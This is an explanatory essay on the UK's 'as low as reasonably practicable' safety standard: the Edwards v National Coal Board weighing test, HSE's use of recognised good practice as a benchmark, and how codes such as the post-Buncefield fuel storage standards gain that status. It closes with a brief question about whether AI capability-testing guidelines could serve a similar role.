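# Recognised good practice as the UK regulator's benchmark for ALARP, and whether AI capability elicitation guidelines could become one

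## What does "reasonably practicable" require?

British safety law requires employers and others to reduce many of the risks they create to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must weigh each risk against the money, time and trouble that a further precaution would take, rather than meet a set number, and may leave the precaution out only if that sacrifice far outweighs the risk it would remove. In most cases, though, the regulator compares what the firm has done with recognised good practice, meaning standards of control that it has already accepted as satisfying the law, instead of doing this weighing afresh.

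### A law that sets goals

The main statute is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 requires employers to protect their employees' health, safety and welfare at work, but only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 extends the duty to others whom the business may put at risk, such as people living near a factory, and section 4 places a similar duty on those who control work premises. A person or organisation under such a duty is usually called a duty-holder. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, enforces the Act together with local authorities. Nuclear sites and railways have their own regulators, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Office of Rail and Road (ORR).

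The statutory phrase is abbreviated as SFAIRP, but risk specialists prefer ALARP. HSE applies the same tests to both. The difference matters only in formal legal documents, which must use the exact words of the legislation.

Duties of this kind are goal-setting. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for nuclear inspectors, contrasts them with prescriptive duties, which fix a definite objective (such as a numerical limit on radiation dose) or the means of reaching it. The 1974 Act also contains some prescriptive duties. Most employers must keep a written safety policy, for example, and that duty is not qualified by "reasonably practicable". But the general duties leave the method to the duty-holder. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for the regulator's new staff, counts this as a great advantage because firms can choose what suits them and try new methods.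 The drawback is that both the firm and the inspector must judge whether the goal has been met.

They judge risk, which HSE distinguishes from "hazard". A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase, loud noise or asbestos dust. A risk is the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm, together with how bad that harm would be. A risk can exist even if nobody has been hurt. The Court of Appeal held in 1993, in a case against the Science Museum, that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, not actual danger.

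### Edwards v National Coal Board

The courts have said little about how the weighing works. HSE treats *Edwards v National Coal Board* as the key case. The Court of Appeal decided it in 1949, before the Act was passed.

Gilles (2002) gives a full account of the litigation in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing*. A mineworker was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell on him and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery mass that does not bind to the material around it, in this case a fossilised tree. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, and excused the owner only on proof that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach. Timber supported roughly half of the four-hundred-yard road.

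The Board replied that nothing had pointed to the hidden defect. To guard against such defects, it argued, it would have to prop every road in every mine, including the perfectly safe ones, which would be an impossible burden. The plaintiff's lawyers argued that cost had no place in the defence at all. The trial judge found for the Board, but the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed him. All three appeal judges accepted that a disproportionate cost could excuse the owner, but the Board lost because it had not proved that the cost was disproportionate.

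Regulators still quote Lord Justice Asquith's version of the test. He held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". If there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice, the owner has discharged the onus. Asquith took the idea from Lord Atkin's judgment in *Coltness Iron v Sharp*, a House of Lords case from the previous decade about an engineer who had taken the guard off a machine for a few minutes to repair it. Atkin had written of time, trouble and expense "so disproportionate" to so short a danger, and Asquith added the word "gross".

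Two features of the judgment are especially important in practice. The duty-holder bears the burden of proof, so a lack of evidence about costs counts against the firm and not against the injured worker. The owner must also make the computation before the accident. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a short summary of the case, reports that the Board's officials had never considered whether supporting this road was reasonably practicable, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support. The Board was in effect asking the court to find a disproportion between cost and risk that the Board itself had never looked for.

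The judges did not agree on how much of the Board's operation to consider. Singleton looked only at the road where the man died, and saw no reason why the owners could not have timbered its whole length. Asquith thought the Board's evidence was insufficient for either the single road or the mines as a whole. Tucker looked mainly at the particular part of the mine but would also have heard evidence about the owner's total obligations. The Board had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident, and could have tried to show that it had a plan for securing all the roads, with some areas given priority, but it offered no such evidence. Gilles reads the disagreement as a sign that cost-benefit reasoning was new to everyone in the courtroom, which seems right given how little evidence on cost either side brought.

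The unit of comparison still matters, because almost any precaution looks too expensive when its cost is added up across a whole industry. ORR now takes a position close to Singleton's, that duty-holders should make the assessment at the level of the activity that could cause harm. If the cost of a precaution on one piece of equipment is proportionate to the risk of a death, the duty-holder should take it, however many similar pieces it owns. HSE also wants firms to consider risk across the whole system, but a measure too expensive to apply everywhere may still be reasonably practicable at the locations where the danger is greatest or the measure costs least.

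### The test as an inequality

The weighing can be put in one line. Let *C* be the sacrifice a measure involves, *B* the benefit of the risk it removes, both in pounds, and *F* the proportion factor (HSE also calls it the disproportion factor). The duty-holder must take the measure unless

*C* > *F* × *B*

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis *F* equals 1, and a measure that costs more than it yields fails. Under ALARP *F* is greater than 1, so a measure can cost more than its benefit and the law will still require it. This is what lawyers and regulators mean by a bias on the side of safety. (Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* reports a later Supreme Court view that the disproportion need not be gross, but regulators have kept the word.)

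HSE says in its principles for inspectors that it has no algorithm for setting the size of *F*; the duty-holder has to argue for a figure in the light of all the circumstances. HSE believes that the factor should rise with the risk. It bases this on Tucker's remark in *Edwards* that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry, but concedes that no authoritative case law settles the point. It also thinks the judgement should reflect the possibility of many deaths at once, because it considers society more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

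Some working figures do exist. In separate guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE records that its nuclear specialists start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they start from 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high. These figures date back to evidence for the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. The division responsible for other major hazards uses similar rules of thumb. These are the working practices of particular regulators, and no court has adopted them.

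According to HSE's introduction for new staff, spending £1m to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent a major explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Most decisions fall between these extremes, and HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* puts numbers on one of them.

The checklist's example is a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. In 2003 values, a death counts as £1,336,800, a permanently incapacitating injury as £207,200, a serious injury as £20,500 and a slight one as £300, for a total of about £37m. The explosion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year and the plant will run for 25 years, so the expected benefit of eliminating the risk is about £37m × 1/100,000 × 25, or £9,283. HSE thinks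 a factor above 10 is unlikely here. At a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to roughly £93,000, and it would have to justify using a smaller factor.

Applied to the two extreme cases, the same prices clearly support HSE's judgement on the bruised knees, but the explosion is less clear. Five slight injuries come to £1,500, so even a factor of 10 would justify spending no more than £15,000. Counting deaths alone, 150 of them come to about £200m, so £1m would be well worth spending if the explosion were otherwise certain. At the odds of the chemical plant, however, the expected benefit is about £50,000, and a factor of 10 would justify only about £500,000, half the price of the measure. The example feels obvious because it leaves out how likely the explosion is. That is acceptable in a teaching example, but likelihood is what firms find hardest to know about rare disasters.

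HSE warns in its checklist that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a result which exceeds the threshold by less than that margin is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure, unless the firm has already used the most cautious value. The monetary values also go out of date. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a good practice guide for the pipeline industry, is a second edition, published seven years after the first, partly to update its value for a prevented fatality. For most decisions, HSE does not expect a formal analysis of this kind. A qualitative comparison is enough where, for instance, the cost is plainly high and the gain marginal. Even a full cost-benefit analysis cannot settle an ALARP case on its own.

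### What goes on the scales, and what stays off

When calculating the sacrifice, a firm may count the cost of installing, operating and maintaining the measure, and of any production lost as a direct result. It must exclude luxury versions of the measure and subtract any savings. A firm that could fit a new guard during planned maintenance cannot justify refusing to do so by citing the cost of a special shutdown.

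Its own bank balance stays off the scales. HSE does not treat a duty-holder's ability to afford a measure, or the viability of a particular project, as a legitimate factor, because the regulator has to offer firms a level playing field. ONR takes the same line for nuclear operators. Otherwise a struggling company could lawfully expose its workers to dangers that a rich competitor would have to remove. Lord Justice Denning put the thought more bluntly in a negligence case of the early 1950s about a window cleaner who fell from a sill: employers who could not afford adequate safeguards should not ask men to do the work at all. (The House of Lords upheld the result on narrower grounds.)

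The duty-holder has to consider only risks that are reasonably foreseeable and that it can control or mitigate. These include outside events whose consequences it could reduce. If several options are reasonably practicable, the duty-holder must choose the option, or combination of options, that leaves the least risk. HSE will not accept a much cheaper option that protects people less well.

ALARP does not mean zero risk. Some risk will nearly always remain, so harm will sometimes happen even where the duty-holder has done everything the law requires, which HSE's introduction for staff acknowledges is "an uncomfortable thought for many people". Only stopping the activity would remove the risk entirely, and the courts have been reluctant to demand that. In *Latimer v AEC*, another 1950s negligence case in which the judges balanced risk against precaution, a storm flooded a factory of some fifteen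 acres and left an oily film on the floor. The firm spread all its sawdust, about three tons, but could not cover everything, and a man on the night shift slipped and crushed his ankle. The trial judge thought the firm should have closed the works, but the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords disagreed.

The standard also allows different levels of risk at different plants. Fitting a safeguard to an old plant can cost far more than designing it into a new one, and the old plant may have fewer years left to benefit from it. Both plants can therefore be ALARP even if the old one is more dangerous.

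### Too many hazards to weigh

Taken literally, *Edwards* would require every duty-holder to carry out this computation for every hazard on its premises, and every inspector to check the result. An ordinary workplace has a great many hazards, and HSE accepts that making firms address all of them formally would be an "excessive and largely useless burden". There is also no algorithm for the factor, and the inputs are very uncertain, so two careful firms with the same machine could reach opposite answers, and an inspector would have little reason to prefer either. A small employer deciding how to guard a saw has neither the accident statistics nor the staff to make the computation more reliable.

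Most of these hazards, however, are not new. Thousands of firms use similar saws and ladders, and there are only a few sensible ways to control the danger. If someone does the weighing carefully for the common case, other firms can compare their own precautions with the result. This shared benchmark makes such an open-ended duty workable for people who are not risk analysts, and it gives firms and inspectors a common standard to refer to when they disagree.

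Testing AI models raises a similar problem, because a developer can always spend more time and money on drawing out what a model can do, and no formula determines when it has done enough. Without a shared benchmark, each developer has to decide this for itself, and outsiders have little to check its decision against.

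## How does following good practice replace the calculation?

When inspectors judge a firm by good practice, they compare its existing or proposed precautions with those they would normally expect for the hazard. Nobody estimates a probability or puts a price on an injury. This comparison can replace the weighing that *Edwards* requires, but only because HSE uses "good practice" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech.

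### The definition

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), a guide for inspectors, defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has judged and recognised as satisfying the law. The firm must apply them to "a particular relevant case in an appropriate manner".

"Standards" is the loosest term. Most standards are documents, but HSE can also recognise an unwritten practice if an industry has defined it well and follows it. How much detail a standard needs depends on the hazard and the complexity of the work.

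"Judged and recognised" means that an industry cannot decide for itself that its usual practice counts as good practice. HSE warns firms not to assume that a practice reduces risks ALARP just because it is universal. HSE tells its new staff that it decides what counts by consensus, after discussion with employers, trade associations, unions, suppliers, safety professionals and other government departments. It has also published the conditions that a practice must meet. A court can still disagree with HSE about whether a firm has complied.

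"Satisfying the law" refers to whichever law governs the situation. Some duties are absolute, and others require what is "practicable" or "reasonably practicable", so good practice is a wider idea than ALARP. Occasionally the law makes following good practice a duty in itself, not just a way of showing that someone has met a broader one. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE's account of how it makes decisions, gives the example of laboratories that work with genetically modified micro-organisms. The regulations list 14 accepted principles of microbiological practice and workplace hygiene that these laboratories must apply.

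HSE's recognition is conditional because the definition ends by requiring that the standard be applied to a relevant case in an appropriate manner. HSE recognises a standard for a type of work and does not approve each firm's use of it. Once everyone accepts what good practice is, HSE expects most of its discussion with a duty-holder to be about whether the standard fits the case and how well the firm has applied it.

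HSE can also stop recognising a practice as good. New technology may give better control, or an existing control may become cheaper. Researchers may learn more about the hazard, or people may stop accepting the level of risk that the old standard leaves. HSE therefore keeps its acceptance of good practice under review and expects duty-holders to do the same.

### Why the weighing need not be repeated

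For a familiar hazard, the people who established the good practice have usually already considered the risk to individuals, the cost, the technical feasibility and whether the remaining risk was acceptable. A firm that follows the practice is therefore relieved, in HSE's words, "of the need (but not the legal duty)" to consider those things explicitly.

A standard could fully replace the calculation only if every precaution it contains were reasonably practicable, so that its cost did not exceed *F* × *B* in the previous section's inequality, and every precaution it leaves out were grossly disproportionate. The people who wrote the standard can check both conditions only for a typical site, and a particular firm's site may not be typical.

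HSE relies more on the assumption that the precautions in a standard are reasonably practicable than on the assumption that further precautions are not. It does not normally accept less protection than current good practice would give. But it says only that it "may accept" good practice as a sufficient demonstration of part or all of the computation, so a dutyholder who follows good practice may still have to do more.

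The limits that once applied to dangerous substances at work show why following good practice can't always be enough. As HSE described the system in 2001, some substances had serious effects and no identifiable safe threshold. The maximum exposure limit for such a substance was normally the level that was reasonably practicable in the work activity where exposure was hardest to control. No employer was allowed to exceed it. Because the limit was set for the hardest case, employers who could control exposure more easily also had to get it as far below the limit as was reasonably practicable.

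A firm that follows good practice must still carry out the risk assessment that the law requires, which means identifying the hazards, working out who might be harmed, evaluating the risks and deciding whether the existing controls are enough. It also remains responsible for the result. If it misapplies a standard written for a different sort of site, it has failed in its duty, even if the people who wrote the standard weighed the risks and precautions carefully.

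### The inspector's questions

An inspector has to find out whether relevant good practice exists, whether it covers all the risks, and whether the firm has applied it properly.

For an ordinary workplace, the answer to the opening question is usually yes. If it is no, as with some new technologies, the firm should follow whatever good practice partly applies and then consider what more it could do. The presumption is that it will take those extra measures unless a comparison of risk and sacrifice from first principles rules them out. This approach was a policy of the Health and Safety Commission, which HSE then advised and assisted. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* quotes the commission as stating that enforcing authorities "may legitimately expect" firms to follow relevant good practice, and that firms must make their own assessment where no good practice is clearly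 established.

Coverage is easier to get wrong, because a standard usually deals with one hazard and a workplace contains many. HSE, for example, helped the UK Lubricants Association write a good practice guide on handling and disposing of metalworking fluids. A machine shop that follows the guide has dealt with the fluids, but it needs other standards for its machines' noise and moving parts. Hazards can also combine in ways that no standard covers. HSE lists this among the situations where the decision is no longer straightforward and a cost-benefit analysis may help.

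Applying good practice properly means having the controls in place when people need them. A firm cannot usually switch them off just because a job is short. In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE notes that controls derived from good practice apply regardless of the length of exposure. The calculation, by contrast, takes duration into account. Controlling a danger that lasts a tenth as long brings, other things being equal, a tenth of the benefit, and Lord Atkin weighed the shortness of the danger among other factors in *Coltness Iron v Sharp*.

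### Using a different method

HSE will accept an alternative to the recognised method if it has assurance that the risks are no greater than they would be under good practice. The regulator's introduction for new staff says the firm has to show HSE that its measures are "at least as effective". The cost-benefit checklist is the most demanding, because it allows a firm to use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against relevant good practice only if the firm has shown "unequivocally" that its alternative is at least as effective.

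The firm therefore has to prove something different from what the *Edwards* test requires. It compares the risk under its own method with the risk under good practice, and cost plays no part. A cheaper method is acceptable if it protects people equally well, but normally not if it protects them slightly less well, however much money it saves. The firm doesn't need an accurate figure for either risk if it can show that its own is no higher, which is often easier. For example, an engineer may not know how often a guard will fail but still be able to show that a new design removes one way of failing and adds none.

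HSE then infers that if the risks are no greater, they "are ALARP for that different approach". This does not strictly follow, because a new method might make some further precaution very cheap. That precaution would then be reasonably practicable, even though the firm had already matched the old standard. The inference works as a rule of thumb because the old standard was supposed to be demanding.

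### New plant and old plant

The benchmark matters most before anything has been built. Those responsible for new plant should start by conforming to current good practice, then consider whether other options would reduce the risk further. On an existing site, the firm can compare each possible improvement with the present situation, but a new site offers no such comparison, and the cost of its safety measures is hard to separate from the cost of building. HSE therefore tells its staff to start with an option they already know to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice, and to use it as the baseline for assessing the alternatives.

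The operator of an existing plant compares what it has with current good practice and adopts the missing measures so far as is reasonably practicable. Here the operator does have to weigh cost against risk, because the expense of retrofitting counts. If the whole upgrade would cost too much, the operator should look for partial solutions or alternatives. When a standards body raises a standard, the operator must likewise examine whether it can bring the plant up to the new level, and must do so if that is reasonably practicable.

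HSE tells its new staff that none of this amounts to a duty to keep raising standards. If sound evidence shows that a hazard is more dangerous than people thought, HSE should press for stronger controls. If it is less dangerous, HSE should accept weaker ones, provided that the risks remain ALARP.

### One plant, two methods

The chemical plant from the previous section shows how far the two methods can diverge. Removing its explosion risk was worth £9,283, which at a factor of 10 gave a ceiling of about £93,000. Suppose now that the company could remove the risk entirely with a pressure-relief system that costs £150,000. (The measures and prices in this part are invented, but the method and the other figures are HSE's.)

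The price is about 16 times the benefit, so the company appears able to refuse. But the price exceeds the threshold by a factor of only 1.6, well inside HSE's factor-of-three margin for uncertainty. If the true chance of an explosion were 1 in 50,000 a year rather than 1 in 100,000, the benefit would double, the ceiling would rise to about £186,000, and the company would have to buy the system. HSE also allows firms to discount future safety benefits by up to 1.5 per cent a year, which would lower the ceiling to roughly £77,000. Deaths account for £6,684 of the £9,283, so the result also depends heavily on whether the explosion would kill 20 people rather than 10 or 40.

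To get even this uncertain answer, the company needs the frequency of an accident that has probably never happened there, the number and severity of the casualties, a price for each, the remaining life of the plant, the cost of the system and a defensible factor. Most real safety measures only reduce a risk, so the company would usually also have to estimate by how much.

Now suppose a recognised standard for this type of process calls for this kind of relief system. The inspector needs to know what the process is, whether the standard covers it at this scale and with these substances, and whether the company has sized, installed and maintained the system as the standard requires. If the plant is new, the company fits the system. Nobody has to estimate how often the plant would explode. HSE's starting point in *Reducing risks, protecting people* is that controls must at least meet the standard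 of good practice "irrespective of specific risk estimates".

At £150,000 the calculation was inconclusive, and the standard settles the matter. If the system costs £300,000, the two methods conflict. That cost is more than three times the ceiling and outside HSE's margin for uncertainty, so a company that trusted its own figures would not install it. HSE would still expect a new plant to have the system. That is reasonable if the standard was written with plants like this one in mind, because it then reflects judgement based on many plants, while the company relies on a single estimated frequency that it has an interest in keeping low. If this plant is much safer than the typical one, the company overspends by following the standard.

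On an existing plant, the £300,000 cost would count as a reason not to retrofit the full system. This seems to conflict with the checklist's rule against using cost-benefit analysis to resist good practice. The most natural reading is that a standard written for new plant is "relevant" to an old one only as far as the operator can reasonably apply it. The operator would still have to consider lesser measures. A smaller vent that halved the risk would be worth £4,642, and at a disproportion factor of 10 the company could have to spend up to about £46,000 on it.

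The methods can also disagree in the opposite direction. A £20,000 sensor might prevent half of the explosions but not appear in the standard. Under the calculation, the company must fit it, because £20,000 is well below £46,000. An inspector who only compared the plant with the standard would not ask for it. With 20 lives at stake, HSE would probably look beyond the standard, as it does for high hazards generally, but in a small workshop a cheap improvement missing from the standard could go unnoticed for years.

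### How much does HSE promise?

HSE describes the benefit of following good practice more cautiously to inspectors than to employers. It tells inspectors that compliance with relevant good practice alone "may be sufficient" to show that risks are ALARP, but may not be in some complex or high-hazard situations. HSE (2024) tells employers that those who follow its guidance "will normally be doing enough to comply with the law". HSE omits "normally" for an Approved Code of Practice (ACOP), a code that it approves with the consent of the Secretary of State. An employer who follows an ACOP's advice will be doing enough, but only on the specific matters that the code addresses.

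The difference is partly due to the intended reader. In *Expert guidance on risk management*, formerly the index page for the inspectors' guidelines, HSE said the guidelines were for cases where the work is unusual and good practice is not yet established, or where there is a risk of disaster. Caution is natural in such cases. The notice to employers appears in publications on familiar hazards, such as ladders and lifting.

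The wordings also cover different documents. "Normally be doing enough" refers to HSE's own guidance. If a firm relies on a British Standard or a trade association's guide, HSE tells its inspectors only that this "may be sufficient". But HSE also says that recognised standards give designers, manufacturers and suppliers of equipment a realistic framework for meeting their duties under section 6 of the Act.

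The evidence supports the claim that a firm has usually done enough if it properly follows good practice that covers its hazards. In 2001 HSE said that, in its experience, adopting good practice controls the risks effectively in most cases. Following good practice amounts to complying with the law only when the practice is set out in an ACOP, and only on the matters the ACOP covers.

### Good practice and best practice

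Some firms do more than good practice requires, perhaps because they have made a public commitment to social responsibility or an agreement with their staff, or because they want to be the best at what they do. HSE calls a standard above the legal minimum "best practice". It lists the idea that such a standard binds everyone once a few employers have adopted it as a common fallacy about ALARP.

The fact that a firm paid for a precaution doesn't prove that the precaution was reasonably practicable, because the firm may have spent far more than the risk justified, for reasons unrelated to the risk. Its example shows only that the precaution is technically possible, which falls short of the *Edwards* test. HSE therefore tells staff not to enforce a higher standard until the regulator has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. A firm that has set itself a higher standard may also relax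 to the accepted one, for instance by just meeting the relevant ACOP.

This rule protects firms that experiment. If every voluntary improvement could become a legal minimum for the firm and its competitors, a cautious company might avoid making any. The drawback is that a better precaution can be in use for some time before HSE evaluates it. Best practice still has a role in design, where HSE suggests that designers compare their plans with the safety levels achieved by the best existing designs.

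### The current status of HSE's documents

Most of these rules come from guidelines that HSE wrote for its inspectors in 2001 and lightly updated in 2003. In June 2025, HSE announced that it was reviewing them and referred readers to the National Archives for what it now calls its "previous historical guidelines" (HSE, 2025). *Reducing risks, protecting people* is now in the National Archives too. HSE said it was turning the document's tolerability framework into web pages and did not intend to change the principles.

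That framework sorts risks into three bands. HSE regards a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as unacceptable for almost any group of workers, and sets the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000. Below about 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable". Between these levels, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits if it is properly controlled and ALARP. A worker who would certainly die if the chemical plant exploded has a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying that way, which falls in the middle band. The legal duty still applies in the lowest band, although HSE may decide that a small further reduction is not worth pursuing.

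HSE's assurance about the principles covers this framework but not the inspectors' guidelines, which contain the definition of good practice and the equivalence route. The central idea is probably safe, because the expectation that controls meet good practice at a minimum also appears in *Reducing risks, protecting people*. By June 2026 HSE had published a longer account of its regulatory approach, where it said that the framework and its principles "have not altered and are still relied on", and that the framework is not guidance for duty-holders. The account refers readers to HSE's Enforcement Policy Statement for how inspectors decide whether a firm has complied, and contains no replacement for the ALARP guidelines.

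Change may come sooner in the nuclear industry. In March 2026 the UK government published *Building our nuclear nation*, its response to a review of nuclear regulation, and told Parliament that an independent panel would examine how regulators and industry interpret the tolerability framework. According to *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, the panel was due to report by June 2026, and the government also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. A statutory definition would affect good practice indirectly, because people who write standards include the precautions they judge to be worth the cost. If Parliament lowered the threshold for gross disproportion, some precautions in existing nuclear standards would be harder to defend as a legal minimum.

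## How does a code, standard or industry guide gain this status?

A code or guide becomes good practice when HSE judges that firms that follow it properly will satisfy the law. Parliament has set a procedure for only one type of document, the Approved Code of Practice (ACOP). For everything else, HSE applies its own conditions and tries to reach agreement with the people affected.

### From approved codes to unwritten practice

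In its guide for inspectors, HSE lists the sources of good practice roughly in order of authority. ACOPs come first, because a minister has consented to each one and they have a special effect in criminal trials. HSE's own guidance comes next. HSE already counts both as recognised good practice, so a firm doesn't have to argue for their status.

HSE may or may not recognise other documents. These include guidance from other government departments, standards from national and international standards bodies, and guidance from organisations that represent an industry or occupation, such as trade federations, professional institutions and sports governing bodies. HSE does not rank these sources. A trade guide written for one type of storage tank may well be more useful to an inspector than a general international standard.

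The British Standards Institution (BSI) publishes national standards, CEN and CENELEC publish European ones, and ISO and IEC publish international ones. A single standard often passes through several of these bodies. For example, BS EN 61511, which covers automatic safety systems in process plants, began at IEC before the European and British bodies adopted it. Committees write standards for many reasons, including trade and compatibility, so publication by one of these bodies does not show that HSE accepts a standard as satisfying safety law.

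Unwritten practice comes last, and it counts only if the industry has settled on it. *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), from the offshore trade body Oil & Gas UK, gives an example where the industry has not. An operator plans to connect a new well to a platform through an 8 km pipeline and must decide whether to fit a seabed valve that could cut off the flow if the pipe leaked near the platform. Some comparable North Sea pipelines have the valve and others do not, so the operator must assess the risk and cost itself. It concludes that the valve is reasonably practicable.

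### Approval under section 16

Section 16 of the 1974 Act sets out the procedure for ACOPs. HSE can draft a code itself, or approve all or part of one that somebody else has issued or proposes to issue. A few useful chapters of a trade association's guide could therefore become an ACOP without the rest.

HSE must consider the code suitable for giving practical guidance on the general duties in sections 2 to 7 of the Act, on health and safety regulations, or on certain older safety laws. HSE's power to approve codes does not cover regulations that deal only with railways and similar transport systems.

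HSE must next consult any government department or other body that it thinks appropriate, and any that the Secretary of State has directed it to consult. The Act does not name employers' groups or trade unions here, so HSE has a good deal of discretion over whom to ask. After the consultation, it must obtain the Secretary of State's consent before it can approve the code. Finally, HSE issues a written notice identifying the code, the date its approval takes effect and the legal provisions it covers.

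The requirement to weigh cost against risk came from policy, not from section 16. The Health and Safety Commission wanted all proposed regulatory action, including ACOPs and guidance, to reflect what was reasonably practicable. HSE told its new staff that this was not always possible, because some regulations implemented European directives that used a different standard.

### HSE's conditions for recognition

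HSE must be satisfied that any practice is "correctly formulated" before recognising it. HSE's conditions concern the practice's content and do not mention who wrote it.

The writers of a code, standard or guide must already have done the weighing described in *Edwards*. HSE expects them to consider the danger to any one individual and, where relevant, the chance of an accident that harms many people at once and the public's concern about the hazard. They must also consider the sacrifice that the precautions involve, the benefits they bring, whether each precaution is technically feasible and how much control it achieves.

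The practice must also favour inherently safer methods, which remove the hazard or avoid the risk altogether, and physical controls that stop the danger at its source. It should use these as much as possible and keep to a minimum the need for procedures and personal protective equipment such as masks, because people forget procedures and wear masks badly. A machine that produces no dust protects workers even when they are careless. HSE's wording still allows masks and procedures where better controls are not enough on their own.

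The practice must also clearly define the circumstances in which it is relevant, because inspectors have to decide whether it covers the case in front of them, and firms need to know when they have gone beyond its scope.

Finally, it must be possible to specify the practice clearly, even if no one has written it down. A written code may still be too general to use. Oil & Gas UK gives the example of the valves that stop equipment from bursting under pressure. One industry code sets maintenance intervals of between one and six years, depending on a valve's failure history, which is too coarse to fix the interval for a particular valve. Another code's method is more exact but too laborious for the hundreds of valves on a platform. The operator in the example has to devise its own method and check that it is consistent with the codes.

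HSE has not said how much evidence it needs for each condition. A guide with a vague scope plainly fails, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a guide's authors gave enough thought to cost.

### Who has to agree

HSE sets no conditions on who writes a standard, so the main protection against a self-serving one is the process of agreeing on it. The groups that HSE consults know different things. For instance, a supplier knows what equipment exists and what it costs, while a union representative may know that night-shift workers don't use it. According to HSE's guide to assessing designs, *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, HSE contributes what it has learned from inspections and accident investigations, along with expert advice.

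The danger is that firms help to decide whether a precaution they would have to pay for is necessary. HSE has the final say over recognition, but some in industry would like to do without it. The trade body Oil & Gas UK quotes HSE's definition of good practice and then adopts a broader one, the recognised practices that "competent organisations" use to manage well-understood hazards. It says this allows a consensus to develop "without reference to the regulator". The work group members it thanks came from oil companies, engineering and consultancy firms, and Oil & Gas UK itself.

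Oil & Gas UK has a point, because useful practices often exist long before a regulator examines them. But under HSE's definition, a practice that only the industry has agreed on is still a candidate for recognition, and a firm that relies on it risks an inspector disagreeing.

According to the design guide, if some duty-holders are achieving "best practice", HSE also considers it reasonable to challenge others in the same line of work about whether that standard has in effect become good practice. This is slightly at odds with HSE's instruction to new staff not to enforce such a standard before HSE has recognised it. The two are compatible if inspectors may raise the question but may not serve a notice on that basis.

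### Fuel storage after Buncefield

In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire and formed a large vapour cloud, which exploded. The fire burned for several days and destroyed most of the site. HSE and the Environment Agency secured convictions against five companies, which had to pay almost £10m in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

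Large fuel depots come under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), which HSE enforces jointly with the environmental regulators. Regulation 4 required operators to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and the regulators treated this as a duty to reduce the risk to ALARP. The regulation did not specify what equipment a petrol tank should have.

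In 2006, the regulators and the industry set up a joint Buncefield Standards Task Group to turn the early lessons into guidance that companies could apply quickly. It published its initial recommendations that October, while the separate Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board was still at work. The board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*, published in March 2007, contained 25 recommendations. The task group published its final report that July. About 70 experts had contributed, and HSE described the result as "enhanced minimum standards of good practice".

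A more permanent body, the Process Safety Leadership Group, took over in September 2007. A senior manager from the chemical company Ineos chaired it. Its members came from four trade associations, the Trades Union Congress, HSE and the two environment agencies, and smaller working groups drafted the detail. The terms of reference for the working group on human factors required industry representatives to have recent, relevant experience of managing operations (UKOPA, 2025). The Leadership Group circulated a draft for consultation in September 2009 and published the final version, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), later that year.

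People living near depots had no seat of their own in the leadership group, although the explosion had damaged homes. The chair wrote in his foreword that the regulators represented society. He called the relationship between regulators and industry "aligned, but not joined", meaning that they worked out solutions together but the regulators could still impose changes alone.

The group's use of BS EN 61511 shows how a general standard becomes a specific benchmark. The standard grades automatic safety systems by safety integrity level (SIL). A system at SIL 1, the lowest level, must fail less than one time in ten when it is needed, and each higher level reduces the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten. The standard gives methods for working out which level a hazard requires, but it does not specify a level for petrol tanks.

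One such method, layer of protection analysis, multiplies the chances that successive safeguards will fail. If, to use invented figures, a tank's gauge failed dangerously once in ten years and the operator missed the problem one time in ten, petrol would overflow about once in 100 years. An independent shut-off at SIL 1 would reduce that to less than once in 1,000 years. Whether this is good enough depends on what could burn and who lives nearby. A company that assumed a more attentive operator might conclude that it didn't need the shut-off.

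The investigation board therefore recommended that regulators and operators agree a common method. The method had to take account of nearby populations, how intensively the depot operated, how reliable the tank gauges were and how closely operators watched them. The leadership group supplied detailed guidance on the analysis and set fully automatic overfill protection at SIL 1 as the benchmark for petrol tanks. An inspector could now ask whether a tank had such a system before arguing about failure rates.

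The group also limited the overfill benchmark to above-ground, unrefrigerated, vertical cylindrical petrol tanks with walls more than 5 metres high that fill at more than 100 cubic metres an hour. Operators of these tanks should meet the guidance in full, even at existing sites. For many other tanks, operators need only take the guidance into account when they choose their precautions.

The guidance is not law. It states that a firm which follows it "will normally be doing enough", and it allows for existing sites where full compliance would not be reasonably practicable. But the regulators had helped to write it, so they did not need to decide afterwards whether to recognise it. Operators also had to compare their tanks with the guidance and record any gaps within six months, and agree an improvement plan with the regulators within nine. Those deadlines did the most to make the guidance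 a benchmark, because an operator who disagreed with it had to explain why to the body that would inspect the site.
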